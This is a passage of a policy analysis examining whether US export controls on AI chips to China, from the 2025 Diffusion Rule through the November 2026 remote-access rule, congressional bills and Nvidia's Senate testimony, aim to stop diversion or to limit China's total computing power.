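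In the same document, BIS gave a second argument that had little to do with diversion. It had based its earlier controls on the view that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of certain military and intelligence services. BIS wrote that, after addressing that danger, it studied large sales to everyone else and concluded that it must restrict quantities sufficient to train the most advanced models. It argued that slower diffusion would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread around the world. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act, under which American leadership in technology is itself a matter of national security.

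Whether a cap serves to stop diversion depends largely on whether buyers who pass the checks can exceed it. Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator that accepted BIS's conditions no longer had to share a cap of 50,000 H100s with its whole country and could eventually hold up to 320,000 of its own. A cap meant to get buyers to accept monitoring would work this way.

But the operator then faced a second limit that no further security measure would raise. BIS said it had estimated the size of the clusters that developers would need to train the largest models, projected their growth over three years, and set the allocations "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". Even if BIS could have verified every chip's location and user, a trusted operator in India would still have had to stay about a year behind.

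A cap on computing power is a quantity restriction even if its purpose is to limit the harm from stolen AI models. A defender of the diversion reading might answer that bigger clusters produce better models, and that spies can steal a model's weights even from a well-run data centre. BIS did fear this, and the Diffusion Rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But when a thief copies a model, the chips that trained it stay with their authorised user, and the danger comes from how much computing power that user lawfully has. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home is also a quantity restriction, since it would have stopped an American company from building too much in Germany, where BIS itself considered the risk of diversion low.

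The national caps served partly to prevent diversion, as Hmaidi and Chang argue, while the ceilings for approved operators limited the quantity of chips worldwide. The January 2026 policy for China shows that these limits were strict in some respects and generous in others. CNAS estimates that the policy allows China perhaps 850,000 H200s. Those chips would have about 17 times the computing power of the ordinary allocation for India or Brazil, but only about two and a half times what a single approved operator could have held in either country in 2027.

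### Objections, and the end of enforcement

Many governments in the middle tier saw the rule as a demotion. The European Union had ten members in the top tier and 17 outside it. Hmaidi and Chang write that a cloud company serving customers in Austria would be tempted to build in Germany, where it would need no permit. They thought the quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run. Much of the European complaint was therefore one of principle, that Washington had decided alone which parts of a single market it trusted.

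Technology companies objected too, as did American partners and allies, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, so nobody ever had to follow the caps. The Diffusion Rule is therefore good evidence of what BIS wanted in January 2025, but it can't show whether caps reduce smuggling.

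In practice, the decision also removed the licence requirement for sales to a company in Malaysia or Brazil with no Chinese parent. For the next eighteen months, the buyer faced no cap or BIS review, and its supplier had to judge whether the chips would stay where they were sent.

### Foundries and chips made to order

A company can get AI chips without buying them from Nvidia by designing its own and paying a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, to make them. The foundry sees the design and the customer's name, but it may not know what the chip is for or whether the customer is acting for somebody else.

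In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as a response to public requests for clearer procedures. The rule shifted the burden of proof from BIS to the manufacturer. When a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised orders an advanced logic chip, the foundry must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip of the most strictly controlled kind, unless the foundry or the company that packages the chip can show otherwise in one of the ways BIS accepts.

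The foundry rule uses a presumption because a foundry cannot be certain what a chip will do or who will use it. Even if it could, the licence requirement would remain, so the rule's purpose depends on the controls it helps to enforce. For Chinese designers, those controls mostly limit quantity. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence. It wanted oversight of companies from those countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

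### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023 they had needed one to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operated. The Diffusion Rule rewrote that part of the regulations to require a licence worldwide. On paper, selling the strongest chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary now required a licence for the same reason as selling them to anyone else in Malaysia. Once BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, an exporter could argue that no enforceable rule covered the subsidiary.

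BIS rejected that argument in its guidance of 31 May 2026, which restated the headquarters requirement. According to BIS, there had been no gap, because the requirement dated from 2023 and BIS had never dropped it. It took the same position in November 2026, when it wrote in the preamble to its new rule that the law "at present" required a licence for such companies.

The drafting favours the other side, which holds that the licence requirements lapsed. Morrison Foerster write that after May 2025 it was unclear which parts of the Diffusion Rule that had codified or reinforced older guidance were still valid. They also write that the November rule "restores" earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, an odd word if nothing had lapsed. BIS seems to have intended the requirements to continue, but the regulations probably didn't say so. Whether it was lawful to ship chips to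 a Chinese subsidiary between the two dates depends on what the regulations said.

The licence requirement does not depend on where the chips go after delivery. A subsidiary that keeps its servers in Malaysia permanently faces the same presumption of denial as one that plans to ship them to Shenzhen. This could be defended as a precaution, since a parent company can order its subsidiary to send chips home. But BIS did not let these subsidiaries earn a licence by accepting inspection, an option it had given other operators in 2024.

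### November 2026: licences for five countries

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for companies that handle chips to manufacture equipment. It replaced the worldwide licence requirement by adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where sales already required a licence.

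*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites only the risk of diversion to justify the choice of countries. The Commerce Secretary may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. According to BIS, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system, and companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

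Of all the rules since 2022, this licence requirement is the clearest case of a control on diversion. Its stated reason would disappear if chips could not be diverted. BIS can refuse a particular sale, but the rules don't limit how many chips an Indonesian or Brazilian company may have, or set a total for either country.

Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States need no licence under this part of the rule, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The exclusion fits a concern with diversion fairly well, because American prosecutors can reach an American cloud company more easily than a Malaysian one, and the American company has more to lose. The exclusion also gives the American company a commercial advantage, since it can install chips in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for BIS to rule on its supplier's application. The text does not show how much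 that advantage mattered to the people who wrote it.

### November 2026: renting to Chinese companies

The rest of the November rule concerns customers who use chips remotely. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips they could not buy, using data centers in third countries, because BIS did not consider providing computing capacity subject to its regulations.

BIS tied the licence to the chips rather than simply declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from a D:5 country or Macau. As the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this narrows the older position without entirely overturning it.

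The control also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips after they arrive. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 5,000 B200s for local customers, and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Although the chips don't move, the rule treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original sale.

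Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat applies to future supplies, perhaps because BIS has less legal authority over an arrangement that began before the rule and has not changed since. It is still a serious threat, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon lose its customers to one that can.

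#### How low the threshold is

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 333 of the newer B200s. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had a limit more than twice as high, and BIS had thought orders that size harmless for any buyer outside the D:5 countries.

BIS said the control should hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models, but 760 H100s are too few to train the largest ones. If each chip ran at 40% of its rated 989 trillion operations a second, a common rate in large training runs, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. That was the point at which the Diffusion Rule had begun to control a model's weights. The low figure makes better sense if BIS also wanted to restrict smaller training runs and the everyday running of models. Its preamble mentions both training and running.

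The threshold applies to each data centre, or each group of linked data centres that share work and data as a unified whole, rather than to the customer's total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, if no other Chinese customer used them, and have 7,000 without anybody needing a licence. Those chips would be nearly useless for training one large model, which requires constant communication between them, but adequate for answering users' questions, since each site can handle its own share. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether the sites count as linked, and whether to separate their Chinese customers from the others.

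#### Diversion or quantity?

Chips stay where they are when a customer logs in remotely, so the control does not prevent diversion in the ordinary sense. In a broader sense, a chip is also diverted when an unauthorised person uses it, wherever it is, so an operator who secretly rents to a Chinese company will now be diverting computing power. But the tenant is unauthorised only because of BIS's new rule, so the broader sense does not explain why BIS made the rule.

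The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that it wanted to stop circumvention of the limits on physical shipments. In the rule, BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for chips sold to Chinese companies. A rule against circumvention has the same purpose as the rule it protects. Under the older requirement, Chinese civilian companies faced a presumption of denial however well BIS could monitor them, so both that requirement and its extension mostly limit the quantity of chips sold.

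BIS also argued on security grounds that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run models that support military and intelligence work. It named weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. A civilian company's model could create all of these dangers even if it were trained in a secure data center in Singapore under a fully disclosed contract. Verifying the customer's identity would not reduce the danger, which comes from what the customer can do with so much computing power.

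Two features of the rule do not fit a strict limit on quantity. First, BIS reviews licence applications under the new control case by case, so good monitoring could help an applicant get a licence. Second, the rule treats buying and renting differently. A Chinese company that wants to buy 1,000 H100s for its own building in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but if it rents them from a Malaysian operator, BIS will consider the facts. This difference makes sense if BIS wants to keep control over the chips, because cutting off a tenant is easier than taking back a chip that has been sold.

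The other feature is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show a user. BIS considers them a smaller threat. A rule meant only to limit China's total computing power would not exempt them, because a Chinese retailer that runs its recommendations in Thailand can use its chips at home for something else. The exemption makes sense only as a judgment about how the chips are used. It therefore depends on the operator being able to tell what its tenant is running.

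The control may also not cover chips used inside the United States. BIS describes it as a restriction on shipments to overseas data centres, and an operator who installs chips in Virginia exports nothing. The new licence requirement therefore does not obviously apply to a Chinese company that rents the same chips in the United States. American officials can watch a data centre in Virginia more closely than one in Thailand, so the omission would be reasonable if they worried about misuse, but it would make little sense if they wanted to deny Chinese companies the computing power altogether.

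On balance, the control limits China's computing power but leaves room for some uses and arrangements that BIS thinks it can supervise. It does not restrict what a Thai or Brazilian company may use for itself. In that respect it is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which required even top-tier buyers to certify that they would not rent companies from outside that tier enough computing power to train a frontier model.

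#### Who wrote it, and who objects

The reasons published under BIS's name may not be its own, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule arrived while members of Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled the investigation of Megaspeed, a diversion case in Singapore involving Nvidia. This may help explain why one document combines licences against diversion in five countries with a worldwide limit on renting.

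Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster suggests mostly practical points for them to raise. An operator must find out who ultimately owns each of its customers, and must add up computing power across sites using a test that is open to interpretation. The usual exemption for a small share of American content does not apply, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by buying servers that a foreign company assembled from mostly foreign parts.

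The firm's more serious complaint is about the rule's statements on the legal status of earlier rentals. Operators had built data centres relying on BIS's older position, and their grievance is fair. But it affects only how BIS should treat old contracts and is no reason to allow new ones.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of its work. The figure does not by itself measure harm to bystanders. If most of that business was Chinese demand above the threshold, the figure largely reflects the rule working as intended. If much of it came from customers who were merely unsure whether the rule covered them, the industry has a better case for a clearer threshold.

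SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them abroad. The rule encourages this because a company can run a model across many small sites but cannot train a large one that way. Under the January 2026 policy, some of the training chips could be H200s that BIS had licensed for export to China itself.

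## What officials, companies and lawmakers say the controls are for

Officials, executives and senators have explained the controls many times, usually less precisely than the rules do. Their statements can clarify what a rule's text leaves out, such as whether the people behind it were thinking of smuggling or of relative power. But a speech doesn't oblige BIS to approve or refuse a licence, and speakers choose reasons that suit their audience. A stated aim deserves most weight when a later rule matches it, or when the speaker would have gained by saying the opposite.

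### The Biden administration: a lead and a fence

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at a technology summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington non-profit. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale" for export controls, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible".

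When Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, he was describing a limit on China's computing power, because the lead shrinks even if a Chinese laboratory buys a powerful chip openly and keeps it in a building that American officials may inspect. His speech is good evidence of the October 2022 rule's purpose, since the rule must have been nearly finished when he gave it. But the rule didn't go as far as the speech. It let Chinese companies buy as many A800s as they liked, which a government set on the largest possible lead would have stopped.

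Biden officials later preferred a milder phrase, "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. At the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023, Sullivan said the chip controls covered a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries, and denied that they were a technology blockade. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had said at Johns Hopkins University that the United States did not design such measures to gain an economic advantage or to stifle China's modernisation.

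The phrase "small yard, high fence" fits either purpose, because it describes how many technologies to control and how strictly. It doesn't settle whether a trustworthy Chinese buyer could ever have an advanced chip. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was blunter at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023, warning chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold and it still enabled AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She objected to what the chip could do, so her warning applied even if every buyer behaved well.

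She did not carry it out. Nvidia sold the H20, a chip designed around such a threshold, throughout 2024, and BIS did not restrict it for the rest of her term. Sullivan had spoken of a "small number of countries", but the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced licensing for the whole world. The Biden officials' statements are fairly reliable evidence that they worried about China's total capability, but they sometimes overstated and sometimes understated how far the rules would go.

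### The Trump administration: keeping China dependent

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Explaining the reversal on CNBC on 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the aim was to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that if Nvidia could not sell in China, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would have the market to itself and could use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad.

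This argument supports neither of the two purposes very well. A government that wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips should want to sell them in large numbers, not cap sales. It also has little reason to track a weak chip after delivery, because a Chinese company that resells its H20s to another Chinese company spreads the dependence. The argument does allow a limit on how powerful each chip can be, and Sacks and Lutnick both assumed that Nvidia's best products would stay out of China.

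Administration officials also gave other reasons. Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which makes the control leverage in trade negotiations. In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December 2025, he wrote on social media that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%, and that the arrangement excluded Blackwell, the newer generation that includes the B200.

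The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and comes from the generation just before Blackwell, so the fourth-best-chip limit that Lutnick described in July lasted less than five months. The January 2026 rule, however, was stricter than the dependence argument implies, since an administration that only wanted Chinese developers to become addicted would not have capped their supply. In 2026 the administration was evidently pursuing several aims at once. On relative power, it had returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, with China kept about a generation behind.

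Even the administration's allies describe its policy in different ways. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, says Trump's policy is "to prohibit exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern" in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July press release published by an Indiana radio station. His description is accurate for Blackwell, while Lutnick's account of selling chips to keep China hooked is accurate for the chips just below it. Both men could claim to be defending the president's policy while Banks argued for fewer sales and Lutnick for more.

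The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement of 15 November 2026 is more guarded than any of these remarks. It contains neither "China" nor "diversion". BIS wrote of preventing the circumvention of "existing restrictions on access", where "access" covers renting a chip as well as owning one, and of ensuring that nobody exploits sensitive technology in ways that threaten national security. The announcement also leaves out the new licence requirements for five countries, the part of the rule that BIS did justify by the risk of diversion.

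### Nvidia and the hearing of 3 December 2026

Nvidia has the most to lose from a limit on how many chips can be sold, and for years its executives argued that there was little diversion. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and pointed out that the newest systems weigh nearly two tons. That month the company mocked the AI developer Anthropic for telling "tall tales" about smugglers who hid chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters.

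Huang gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, on 3 December 2026. He said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee was examining Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the diversion case, and his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials allege that she has ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang said he had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

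His admission counts for more than his general statements because it was against his company's interest. But it is only evidence that smuggling happens, and doesn't explain why the United States restricts chips. The written testimony *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) is a better source for Nvidia's view of that question. Huang's two principles are that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to obtain more of them than any other country. He also wrote that "diversion is not acceptable".

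The first principle is an argument against limiting worldwide sales and, read literally, against limiting sales to China. The second is more surprising because Huang accepted in it that the number of chips each country holds matters. But it is easy to satisfy. China could obtain nine-tenths as many advanced chips as the United States without violating Huang's principle, though this would violate Sullivan's. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish digest of other outlets' reports, Huang also told the senators that China should be able to buy older generations of technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. Lutnick made the same argument in 2025.

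Overall, Nvidia's position is that the government decides who may not have the chips, the company helps keep chips from them, and everyone else can buy. This is close to the pure diversion view. Huang described new compliance posts, a board committee on export controls and a system called Fleet Intelligence for detecting smuggling, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. The view may be right, but he also has an obvious commercial reason to hold it, since every lawful sale earns Nvidia money and every smuggled chip now reduces its support in Congress.

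The senators disagreed about the harm. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Republican Tim Scott, began with smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, which he treated as ways of evading the rules. He then said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". That statement would apply even to an H200 that BIS had licensed, but Scott did not say whether he meant it to.

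Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. Read strictly, that is a reason to keep chips from the military and its suppliers. But Warren is also an original cosponsor of a bill that covers buyers in China whether or not they have any military connection. Her statement and the bill are consistent only if one believes, as BIS did in 2022, that nobody can reliably separate China's civilian companies from its armed forces, or that the computing power is dangerous whoever holds it.

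Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, raised a third complaint when he asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed while American companies wanted the same chips. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). The exchange was not about where the chips ended up, and Van Hollen's question would have applied equally if Megaspeed had kept them all in Singapore for its own use.

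Lutnick will have a chance to explain the policy to the committee himself on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

### AI developers who want tighter limits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the most explicit case for limiting quantity. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that building AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. He argued that China could smuggle thousands or tens of thousands, but probably not millions, so well-enforced controls could decide whether one country or two had such systems. On this argument, preventing smuggling is a way to limit the total number of chips China obtains, so a small amount of smuggling is tolerable but a large lawful sale is not.

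Amodei kept to that view when the policy changed. At Davos in January 2026, he compared the decision to sell advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic had also backed the Diffusion Rule in April 2025, but it asked BIS to lower the limit on the exception for small orders, which smugglers could exploit by using many buyers. It also asked for more enforcement money.

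OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House were somewhat different: they favoured keeping the Diffusion Rule's tiers and the ban on China, but with more countries in the top tier so that American AI would spread faster among friendly governments. Both companies compete with Chinese developers and buy the same scarce chips, so they gain commercially when China gets fewer. Nvidia has the opposite interest, so both sides have a commercial stake in what they recommend.

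### The Chinese government's charge of containment

Beijing has said from the start that the security reasons are a pretext. On 8 October 2022, the day after the first rule, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, where the United States answered that the organisation had no authority to judge national security matters. In March 2023, President Xi Jinping told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In July 2026, when lawmakers put new chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply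 chains*).

Sullivan's speech and the country-wide licence requirements largely confirm the first part of the charge, that the United States wants to limit China's computing power. The evidence is weaker for the second part, that it does so to hold back China's economy and not for security. BIS exempted most gaming chips in 2023 and commercial recommender systems in 2026, which it would have had reason to restrict if it wanted to hold back China's economy. But no Chinese company could escape the 2022 rule by proving that its business was harmless, and Chinese officials can fairly ask what the United States would lose by allowing this if its aim were purely military.

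Beijing would not welcome controls aimed at stopping diversion either. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. The episode suggests it would be hard to get China to accept monitoring in return for unlimited sales.

### Three bills, three aims

Members of Congress have addressed the controls' different aims in separate bills, so the bills' purposes are easier to tell apart than those of BIS's rules.

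#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced this bill in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led a House version. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips have a mechanism to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not at its declared location or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. The Commerce and Defense departments would also study further security mechanisms and could add requirements later.

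Those provisions do not change how many chips a lawful buyer may have. Cotton presented the bill as a way to sell more, arguing that better security would let the United States widen access to its technology. The bill is therefore aimed almost entirely at stopping diversion, and it would have no point if chips could not be diverted. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer objected to the related idea of building kill switches and backdoors into chips, saying that hackers and hostile governments would find them. Whether location tracking can work without such weaknesses is a technical question separate from the bill's purpose.

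#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

This bill would regulate the sales themselves. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the House version, which his committee approved in January 2026 by a large bipartisan majority. It would treat chip exports to China somewhat like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to review a licence and the power to block it by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so lawmakers would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale the administration wanted. The requirement to notify Congress might matter more than the power to block a licence. A reviewing committee could object to a weak monitoring plan as easily as to a large number of chips, so the review requirement by itself favours neither stopping diversion nor limiting sales.

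Banks's Senate version followed on 30 April 2026. Its original cosponsors were Republicans Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The bill would forbid blanket approvals and require a licence for any advanced AI chip going to a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Iran, Russia, North Korea and Cuba.

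According to the July summary from Banks's office, the bill would also write the administration's existing ban on exports of the most advanced chips into law for 18 months. Before approving licences for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, take up foundry capacity, break the rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions largely repeat those in the January 2026 rule, but that rule requires the exporter to certify them to BIS, whereas the bill would make the department accountable for a false certification. The summary includes no counterpart to the rule's 50% cap.

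The 18-month ban is a limit on China's computing power, because no amount of monitoring would exempt a Chinese buyer. It would add little in the short run, since BIS already presumes that it will deny licenses for Blackwell chips. But the administration can change that rule on its own, while it would need Congress to lift a statutory ban. A ban starting in late 2026 would expire in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be old technology. That timing fits the goal of keeping China a fixed distance behind better than the belief that it should never have such chips.

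The White House was hostile at first. When the House committee took up its version in January 2026, Sacks endorsed a social-media post that called the bill an attempt to undermine the president's authority. Banks later presented his version as reinforcing Trump's policy, which probably made it easier for Republicans to support.

#### The GAIN AI Act

Banks and Warren had worked together before on the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its defence bill for the previous fiscal year. The act would have required companies to certify, before selling advanced chips to China or another country of concern, that American buyers had been offered the chips, that no American orders were waiting, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

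The bill's immediate aim was to protect domestic supply. It would have stopped exports to China when American demand was high and allowed them to resume when demand fell, even if monitoring had not improved. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. In December 2025 Huang said the bill would harm the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon, both very large buyers of chips, supported it.

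Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove the measure from the final defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The victory was limited, because six weeks later BIS included conditions on American orders and foundry capacity in the January 2026 rule, and Banks's office says these came from the GAIN AI Act. In December 2026 Huang testified that America should have the newest chips first, which concedes the principle but leaves Nvidia to judge when American demand has been met.

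| Bill | Main provision | If diversion were impossible | Place in the 2027 defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking and reports of diversion | The bill would have no purpose | Included |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 18-month ban on the strongest chips, and certification to Congress for weaker ones | The ban and the supply conditions would still apply | Included |
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come first | The bill would still apply | No separate measure, though OVERWATCH contains similar supply conditions |

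### The defence bill of December 2026

All these bills depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so sponsors try to attach measures that might otherwise never reach a vote. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

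The Business Times lists three export-control bills in that text: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Scott, whose committee has jurisdiction, had agreed to include them only on the day of the Huang hearing. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, the critic of the H200 policy and a former National Security Council official, said the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. BIS had already required such licences by rule three weeks earlier, but a statute would help settle the doubt about its authority over rented computing power.

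The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and the full House could vote on it the same week. It would then need to pass the Senate and be signed by the president to become law.

Combining the bills changes the effect of the Chip Security Act. Cotton argued in 2025 that better tracking would allow wider sales. Under the negotiated package, tracking might still lead to wider sales in Malaysia or India, but a Chinese company would remain under the Blackwell ban even if it let American officials track every chip. Cotton sponsors the Chip Security Act and cosponsors the other bill, which is consistent if the aim is to stop diversion everywhere and limit quantity only in China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had signalled this direction in November, when he told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to the technology. Reuters, which reported his remark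 in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), gave the usual justification for American policy, which is to keep the chips from benefiting the Chinese military. Johnson's stated aim is broader because it covers the whole country.

### What the public told the Reagan Institute

Banks supported his case with the Ronald Reagan Institute's 2026 National Defense Survey, an opinion poll published on 3 December, the day of the hearing. IANS reports that 64% of respondents said American policy on the semiconductor trade should prioritise preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24% preferred letting American companies sell their technology abroad. On a separate question, 57% wanted the government to strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% were against it.

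Banks told the Reagan forum that over 60% of Americans thought the country should not send its highest-end chips to China. That figure came from the question about priorities, while the question about sales produced 57%. The gap is small, but it matters because people can want to prevent a Chinese military advantage and still think careful screening of buyers would be enough. Some respondents may have held roughly that view, since opposition on the question about limits was 12 points higher than support for foreign sales on the first question.

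The survey is good evidence that most Americans put security ahead of sales. It can't show whether they want the controls to stop diversion or to limit sales, since neither question was about a closely monitored sale to a Chinese civilian company, which controls aimed only at diversion could allow.

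## What licensing and enforcement show

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States stopped sales of one chip to China, allowed them again, and then opened the way for sales of a chip with more than six times the processing power. It gained little new ability to monitor chips in China during that time. Over roughly the same period, prosecutors brought the first large chip-smuggling cases, and BIS asked Congress to nearly double its budget. The licensing decisions are easier to explain as attempts to gain revenue and bargaining power than as attempts to stop diversion or limit sales. The enforcement effort shows real concern about diversion, but it has very few staff.

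### The H20, stopped and released

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the H20 to China. The chip's TPP was below the published thresholds, so the government based the requirement on memory bandwidth and connection speed instead, covering any chip that matched the H20 on either. Fast memory is especially important for running a finished model, and the H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

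Nvidia told investors it had been told the licence requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". That wording covers both stopping diversion and limiting sales, because a buyer could use the chips in a supercomputer as it had declared, without diverting them.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August BIS began issuing them, with Nvidia and AMD due to pay 15% of their revenue from the sales. The government had announced no new system for inspecting H20s in China, so the risk of one ending up in a military supercomputer was the same in August as it had been in April.

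Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in sales of the chip for the quarter that ended in late October 2025. The US government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. Nvidia had told investors in August that US officials expected the payment but had not published a regulation requiring it.

### How many H200 licences

When President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25%, and the January 2026 rule added its cap and conditions. Outsiders cannot easily establish how many H200s BIS has licensed since then, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps individual licence applications confidential. They learn of approvals mostly from the companies that receive them.

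In late February 2026, Nvidia said that the U.S. government had approved small amounts of H200s for particular Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The cap therefore did not hold sales back in those first months. The low sales aren't good evidence of American restraint either, since China's government was also hesitating.

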